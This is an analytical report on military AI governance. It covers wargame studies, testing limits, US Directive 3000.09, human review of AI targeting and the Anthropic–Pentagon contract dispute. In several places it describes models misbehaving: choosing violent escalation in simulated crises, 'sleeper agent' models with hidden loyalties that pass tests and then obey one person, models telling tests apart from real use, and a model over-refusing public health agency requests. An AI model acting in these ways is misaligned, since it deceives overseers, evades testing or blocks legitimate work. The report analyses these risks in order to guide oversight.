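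Neither experiment shows how likely a real system is to start a war. The models were producing text about an invented world where nobody could die, and they may have responded as they would to a game or a story. Their choices may also have depended on the wording of the instructions and the consequences built into the simulation. To say that a model is more aggressive than people, researchers would have to give human officers the same briefing and compare their choices. Both experiments used models that are now out of date, so the results do not measure how current models behave. The experiments do show that general-purpose models can choose violent actions in a simulated crisis without being asked to, which gives armies a good reason to test the specific model they plan to use.

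### What testing can establish

Behavioural testing is much better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. If a model agrees to bomb a hospital full of patients in even one realistic test, the army cannot rely on it to refuse, whereas a refusal shows only how the model behaved in that test.

Passing many tests is stronger evidence. If a model's true error rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 error-free tests, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model makes fewer than about 1 error in 1,000, the figure engineers give for a nuclear weapon's strong link. But at Maven's reported pace of about 340 targets a day, even 1 error in 1,000 would mean a mistake every three days on average.

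The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and armies have to do most of their testing in peacetime. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that was trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. It might do badly in the tropics. If engineers keep adjusting it to do better in the European tests, it may even get worse in places its original training covered. A model's performance can also decline after deployment as conditions change, so an army has to keep testing it.

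Tests of legal judgement are also difficult because someone has to supply the right answers. Neel Guha, a computer scientist who spoke at the workshop, listed several things to check about any such test, including whether the cases resemble real ones, how subjective the answers are, and whether the cases could leak into the training data of future models. An army can write thousands of clear cases, such as orders to shoot prisoners, and lawyers will agree on nearly all the answers, but they will disagree on many cases of proportionality. Tests can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model refuses clearly criminal orders than that it judges difficult strikes well.

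Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would respond to real orders, however many cases the test contains.

Researchers can also examine the model itself with interpretability methods, which try to break down its internal calculations into parts and concepts that people can understand. These methods might reveal, for example, that a targeting model relies on the snow around a vehicle instead of the vehicle's shape. Engineers could then test the model on vehicles in different surroundings. But Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. The methods can still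 help engineers find problems, but failing to find any does not prove that a model is safe.

Asking a model to explain its refusals has limits too. Researchers have built systems that set out legal arguments step by step, for instance about US trade secrets or the right to a fair trial. A lawyer can check each step, which helps when a general disputes a refusal. But a sound argument does not prove that the model refused for those reasons, or that it will follow the same reasoning next time.

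### Detecting a secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty is especially hard to detect because its builder wants it to pass the tests. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Such a military model might refuse every unlawful order in testing but later carry out unlawful orders from one particular person.

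Testers cannot feasibly try every possible signal. Suppose the loyalty takes effect only when the model receives a certain four-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible phrases. A tester who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

Auditors therefore need evidence about how the developer made the model. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training data and training code as well as the finished model, and want AI companies to have security that can withstand their own senior executives, who are in the best position to have a secret loyalty built into a model. An audit may still fail if the company is technically far ahead of the auditors. The problem gets worse if AI systems do most of the company's research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then build the same loyalty into its successors.

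An army can reduce the danger of an AI with a hidden loyalty without detecting that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues suggest buying autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could corrupt enough of them for a coup. This works only if the suppliers use AI from different developers, since one corrupted model could otherwise end up in all the weapons. They also recommend a remote off-switch that works without the AI model's cooperation. Someone outside the commanding general's control would need to be able to use it, in case the AI is secretly loyal to that general.

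## What do military directives require, and does human judgment work as a check?

Audits and off-switches protect people only if someone requires the army to have them. Most armed forces set such requirements through directives, which are standing rules that the defence ministry makes for itself. The best-known directive on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

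The directive sets out how the Defense Department must design, test and approve weapons that can choose their own targets, but it bans no type of weapon. It was one of the first policies of its kind, and people soon misread it. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that the campaign group Human Rights Watch took it for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some department leaders treated it as a barrier to developing them.

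### Judgment and testing

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

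Most of the other duties concern whether the weapon works. The service buying it must test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Operators need a display they can understand and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. When engineers change the software, they must retest it to make sure its safety features still work.

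These duties would help the drone unit whose model mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in the snow. Realistic tests for a unit that fights in winter must include winter conditions, and the department must also watch for changes in conditions that require new tests. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires an "acceptable" risk of hitting the wrong target and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

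### Two senior reviews

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

Before development, officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and resists tampering. Before the weapon enters service, they check that tests have confirmed this and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved.

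Some weapons skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or mass attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

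The directive does not apply at all to some technologies, including cyber weapons, mines and any system that is not a weapon. On a plain reading, this excludes decision-support systems such as Maven, even if they help to plan many strikes.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The testing duties still apply, but the directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since set rules for reporting these waivers in the annual defence law, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

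Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. Before the 2023 reissue, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The prospect of a review may have deterred developers, or they may have kept their weapons in the exempt categories. After the reissue, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported.

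### Where a semi-autonomous weapon ends

Whether a weapon needs the reviews can depend more on its user's orders than on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate attacks with other drones. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the drone is semi-autonomous in practice.

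The directive forbids commanders from using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without approval. But if only an operating procedure separates the two uses, a commander could break the rule without an engineer's help.

The definition of a target group lets an operator select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a general class such as one model of tank. A drone that picks out propane tanks by itself, as investigators think the one in Zaporizhzhia did, is therefore autonomous. Just Security describes a case where the definition is harder to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a target a person selected, and whether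 the commander is responsible if they hit something else.

### No human in the loop

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* rejects the common belief that US policy requires a person to approve every strike. It calls Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Defense Department's defences against drones, "simply wrong" for saying in 2021 that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point".

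The department has added to the confusion. In June 2026 an official cited Directive 3000.09 to the Washington news outlet NOTUS and said that "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further action from an operator, and sets out a procedure for approving them. That procedure would have no purpose if the directive required a person to approve each attack. The official's statement may still be a fair description of what US forces have done so far.

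The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the situation. This is reasonable because a ship under attack from 20 missiles can't wait for an officer to approve each shot. The important human decision in that case is to switch the defences on where few other aircraft are flying. A weapon that searches a city for people would need much more human control.

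Nobody can say exactly when an official has broken the directive's rule on human judgment. The rule also protects the judgment of bad commanders as well as good ones. A general who orders drones to fire on peaceful demonstrators is still exercising human judgment. The directive tells commanders to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the military's other rules already require that, and the directive gives nobody new power to stop a commander who disobeys.

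### Legal reviews of new weapons

Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a completed review before it enters service. The lawyers must consider domestic law as well as the law of war.

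A review of this kind can catch a weapon that could never be used lawfully, such as one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians in any setting. It is much less useful against misuse. The drones in the unit could pass because they have many lawful uses, and the general could still send them against demonstrators. The government's own lawyers also usually conduct these reviews in secret.

AI makes the review harder because lawyers need to know how the weapon will behave and depend on testers to tell them. If an update changes the model's behaviour, the old legal opinion may no longer describe the weapon. The directive requires a new legal review when the department modifies a weapon, but somebody has to notice that a routine software update has modified it in a way that matters.

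### The case for speed

In 2026 the Trump administration began to change these rules. On January 9, Hegseth, head of the restyled Department of War, sent his commanders a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He argued that military AI is a race that the fastest adopter will win, and that commercial models improve so quickly that troops cannot rely on versions that are "months or years old".

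The memorandum calls for the forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memorandum also orders a new contract term allowing "any lawful use" of suppliers' AI.

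The board's power could, on its face, extend to the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is not a statute. The under secretary for research is in charge of the board and is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so the person responsible for removing obstacles can also block a weapon.

Hegseth's argument has some merit, because keeping an old model can kill people if a newer one would have recognised a school or an ambulance. But a 30-day deadline leaves little time to find out whether the new model is better. Each new version would need its own 3,000 error-free tests before testers could be confident of an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. Simulators can run that many in a day, but trials with real drones in real weather take much longer.

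### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The new version was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses rivals of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It makes commanders accountable for lawful use and orders officials to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days, but it does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment.

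The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a revision and kept it private. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the rules on testing or human judgment have become weaker.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) predicted that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons while retaining "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The 2023 version has no such requirement, so the department would have to add one if it wanted it.

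Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a hostile state might cause such an incident deliberately. It could turn an allied country against hosting US forces by tricking a hastily tested American weapon into killing people there. Gallego asked whether the department had studied this danger, how it would prevent mistakes by decision-support systems as well as weapons, and whether its group for autonomous warfare had any staff working on civilian harm. He asked for answers by June 26 but had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

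The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the president's memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Just Security recommended that the department keep the directive's structure but clarify its definitions and decide how they apply to AI agents that plan operations and recommend courses of action. In such an operation, much of the autonomy may be in the planning software, even if the weapon is an ordinary missile.

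Horowitz, who has since left the government, was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Armies have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but a weaker interest in reporting mistakes.

A rule can also fail because nobody carries it out. In October 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. It asked one official from each about six principles for responsible AI that the department had adopted in 2021. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was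 in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles, unlike the directive, are guidance. Still, an army that leaves seven of ten such posts empty will struggle to check hundreds of projects, whatever its directives require. The department accepted the GAO's advice to deal with the understaffing but had not acted on it by October 22.

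The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could weaken another check, the separation between testing weapons and using them. The 2023 directive mostly makes the services responsible for designing and testing weapons, and commanders in the field responsible for using them as approved, although Special Operations Command already does both. Vincent reports that the new command's organisers want it to have powers like those of a military service and planned to discuss this with Congress by the end of 2026. If the command both develops and uses drones, the people who want the drones soonest may also be in charge of testing them.

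### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all the ministry's AI, including decision-support systems, and makes named senior officers responsible for its ethical use. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one.

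NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021. They include lawfulness, reliability and "governability", which is also one of the American principles. Members apply the principles themselves, and NATO cannot punish a government that ignores them.

In talks at the United Nations, China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 proposal counts a weapon as "unacceptable" only if it is lethal, operates with no human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself beyond what its makers expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all these conditions, and adding an off-switch would be enough to exempt a weapon from the ban.

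### The Patriot shootdowns

Even a strict rule that a person must approve each attack would help only if that person could recognise a mistake. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system showed in 2003 how hard this can be. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can recommend firing or fire automatically.

On March 23, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

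A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The operators could overrule the system, but they had little time and little information to help them decide.

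The operators also had to pick out a few missiles among many friendly flights. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and only nine Patriot engagements with ballistic missiles. If the system had met every one of those flights and mistaken just 1 in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, compared with nine for real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than four times in five.

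### Who trusts the machine too much

Horowitz and Kahn later studied such trust in an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore lead an officer who was slightly wary of AI to trust it too much.

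The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so trained officers in combat might behave differently. Officers know more about aircraft, but they are also tired and under fire. The result is still a warning for the army, because the number of Maven users doubled during 2026 and many of them probably have little experience.

### How long a person has to check a target

Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NOTUS. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds. Ten teams of reviewers working in parallel all day could spend about 14 minutes on each attack. Spending an hour on each would take about 42 teams.

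The figure does not show how long anyone spent checking each target. Planners may have chosen and checked many of the targets in the years before the war, and large headquarters have many analysts. But the faster software produces targets, the more reviewers an army needs to check them as carefully as before.

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is the best-known case of very brief human checks. In 2024 an intelligence officer told the Israeli magazine +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine's sources said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. The army disputed the account and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

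The effect of human approval can be written as a formula. If a system recommends *N* targets a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch each wrong one with probability *c*, the number of wrong strikes a day is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

As an illustration, a hypothetical system with Maven's reported pace of about 340 targets a day and Lavender's reported error rate of 10% would recommend 34 wrong targets a day. Reviewers would let through about three of these if they caught nine in ten, and 17 if they caught half.

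More time raises *c* only if the reviewer can find information the system does not already have. Early in the war with Iran, US forces struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because out-of-date data labelled it a military site. An officer who checked that label against the same database would have found a match, however long the check took. A recent satellite image or a call to someone who knew the area might have revealed the error.

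Armies could measure *c* instead of assuming that it is high. Airport security services already test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An army could similarly add known false targets to a training version of its targeting software and count how many the officers approve. If they approved 12 out of 40, the estimate of *c* would be 70%, and the army would know that it needed more reviewers, better information or fewer targets.

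A reviewer, like a keyholder, must also be independent of the commander. An officer who fears losing a promotion, or whose commander counts approvals, may approve a doubtful target.

### The people who can rewrite the rules

The officials who conduct the US senior reviews all answer to the president, as does the deputy secretary who can waive the reviews. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive, Hegseth told officials in a memorandum to align existing AI policy with his strategy, and the president then ordered a new version. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress.

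This flexibility is useful when technology changes fast. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. A yearly review could tighten a weak rule as easily as loosen a strict one. Directives also constrain lower-ranking officers quite well. Superiors can punish a colonel who skips the tests on a new drone, because skipping them breaks an order.

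Military directives offer little protection against the leaders who issue them. A president who wanted to use autonomous weapons unlawfully could first change the directive, or have the deputy secretary waive the reviews, and the public might not find out. An outsider could not sue to enforce NSPM-11's promises on civil liberties, because its last clause rules out any right enforceable in court. Only a statute would prevent the executive from changing or waiving the rules on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel approved a first attempt at such a statute in the summer of 2026.

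## Can the companies that supply the models limit their use?

Private companies make the most capable AI models, so their contract terms might restrain leaders who can change or waive the military's own rules. A defence minister can rewrite a directive alone, but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. In 2026 a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, tested whether a supplier's terms could have this effect.

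### What a supplier can control

A supplier has five main ways to limit how a customer uses its model. Most of them are less effective when the model runs on a classified network, which the supplier's staff cannot access.

| Means of control | In the supplier's own cloud | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | The promise is the same, but the supplier cannot see whether the customer keeps it |
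| Training | The model refuses certain requests | The refusals remain, unless the supplier trains a more permissive version |
| Hosting | The supplier runs the model and decides who gets access | The military or its contractor runs the model |
| Monitoring | The supplier can detect forbidden uses and block them | Any records stay with the military |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off access at once | The supplier can only withhold the next version |

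Monitoring can be weak even in the supplier's own cloud. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody at the company can look for patterns later. The company could miss, for example, 10,000 requests from the same office to summarise people's phone records, which would suggest mass surveillance even though any one of them may be innocent.

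Anthropic has very little control over Claude Gov, the military version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests, and the scoring software cannot block anything. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. It can only train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they use it. Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore "purely contractual".

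Training a model to refuse certain requests is the only technical control that remains in place when the model moves to a classified network, because the refusals are in its weights. This training can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

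A supplier that hosts its model can withdraw it quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration put export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). Because the government wanted the models withdrawn, the episode doesn't show whether a supplier could resist the state.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic had been willing to do military work. It held a Top Secret clearance and, from July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the department allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans probably would not have prevented Claude's reported role in organising 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war with Iran, as long as people made the final decisions.

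In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", which Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memorandum then required in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

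The two sides also distrusted each other over how the bans would work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions if officials called to ask permission in real time. He saw this as a demand for a say in military operations. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

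The negotiations then broke down within days:

- On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company's products from sensitive systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On February 26, Anthropic publicly refused.
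- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.
- On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
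- On March 9, Anthropic sued.

### What the rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The terms it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, except to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That exception is narrow, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike and the department can rewrite the directive. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

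OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared employees involved. On paper, OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic but kept more technical control, whereas Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its terms. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic lost, but the criticism would be fair if the safety software could block only what the contract already forbade.

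Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days earlier. Google reportedly followed in April. According to press accounts, its contract includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also denies Google any veto over lawful military decisions. Such wording gives Google no way to enforce the limits the parties intended.

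### Judge Lin's ruling against the government

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review some supply-chain designations, while other claims belong in a trial court. In the trial court case, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27.

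Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo justifying the designation. Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by blacklisting the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

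The designation before Lin rested on section 3252, a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that a company that openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. The department had also broken the law's procedures. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

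The department's account of the danger had changed too. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not order the department to keep buying Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority.

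### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny reports that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The company's lack of a remote off-switch did not matter, because the military has to keep replacing its models and cannot use ones "trapped in amber".

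The majority found no retaliation. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions on AI safety. It also held that the department could act first and hear the company's response afterwards, because speed was necessary.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside acts such as sabotage, so she read the word as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

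Her warning is persuasive because every developer shapes its model through training. If that counts as manipulation, the law could cover any AI supplier whose model might refuse a military request. In the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

### Why both rulings can stand

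The courts reviewed separate decisions under separate laws. Section 3252 applies only where there is an adversary, while section 4713 applies to any person. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law. In a filing quoted by MLex (2026), the department had also called the designations "distinct agency actions".

The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Both concern the same dispute and officials, but Lin concluded that the government was punishing criticism and the appeals court concluded that it was not. Both rulings can stand because they cover different measures. The department may keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors provide, but it may not enforce the government-wide ban or stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

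On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect in the meantime.

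### Who should set the limits?

The department's best argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own bans, an operation that used software from five companies would have to follow five sets of company rules. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells the military an essential system and then reserves control over lawful uses of it.

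The department also fears losing a system in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly. A supplier that runs the service itself can disrupt operations, as the speed limit did to Ukrainian drone missions in October. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov, but a later version might contain new refusals, and no set of tests can rule out a hidden one. This risk is real, but it applies to every supplier's models.

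These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to blacklist one. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the department could simply decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The department replied that cancelling its own contract would not remove Claude from products it buys from other contractors. But Michael had not given this reason in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with subcontractors.

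Anthropic's two bans need separate defences. The main argument for the ban on lethal autonomous warfare is that the models aren't reliable enough for it, and a maker knows a good deal about where its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise set a maximum load without claiming authority over military operations. The department can test the model to check whether it is reliable, and the case for the ban would weaken if later models proved to be.

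Anthropic's surveillance ban rests on a judgement that the law has a gap, because US agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst might need days to piece together one person's movements and friendships from such data, whereas a model could do it for millions of people. Anthropic is right about the gap, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its ban is easiest to defend as a stopgap until Congress decides.

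An "all lawful uses" term does not permit unlawful orders. A general who used a model to plan an attack on peaceful demonstrators would violate both OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's. Bans that go beyond this term matter for uses that are dangerous but legal, or whose legality is disputed. For a clearly unlawful order, it matters more whether the company would find out, and on a classified network it probably would not.

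### When a rival will sell without limits

Having several suppliers makes refusal a weaker safeguard, because a government needs only one of them to agree. Requiring several keyholders to approve a weapon's use has the opposite effect, because any one of them can block it. Suppose four companies make models good enough for a particular task, and each has an 80% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the government punishes the first to refuse and the others' chance of refusing falls to 50%, the chance that all four refuse drops to 0.8 × 0.5³, or 10%.

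Hegseth made the same point at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. The punishment also affected companies other than Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for contractors in general.

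A supplier's refusal can still cause a delay. The department allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, because its staff and contractors had built Claude into their work. Like the time needed for retraining, this delay hinders a general planning a sudden coup more than it hinders a president. But the delay helps little if the old model keeps working in the meantime, as Claude Gov did.

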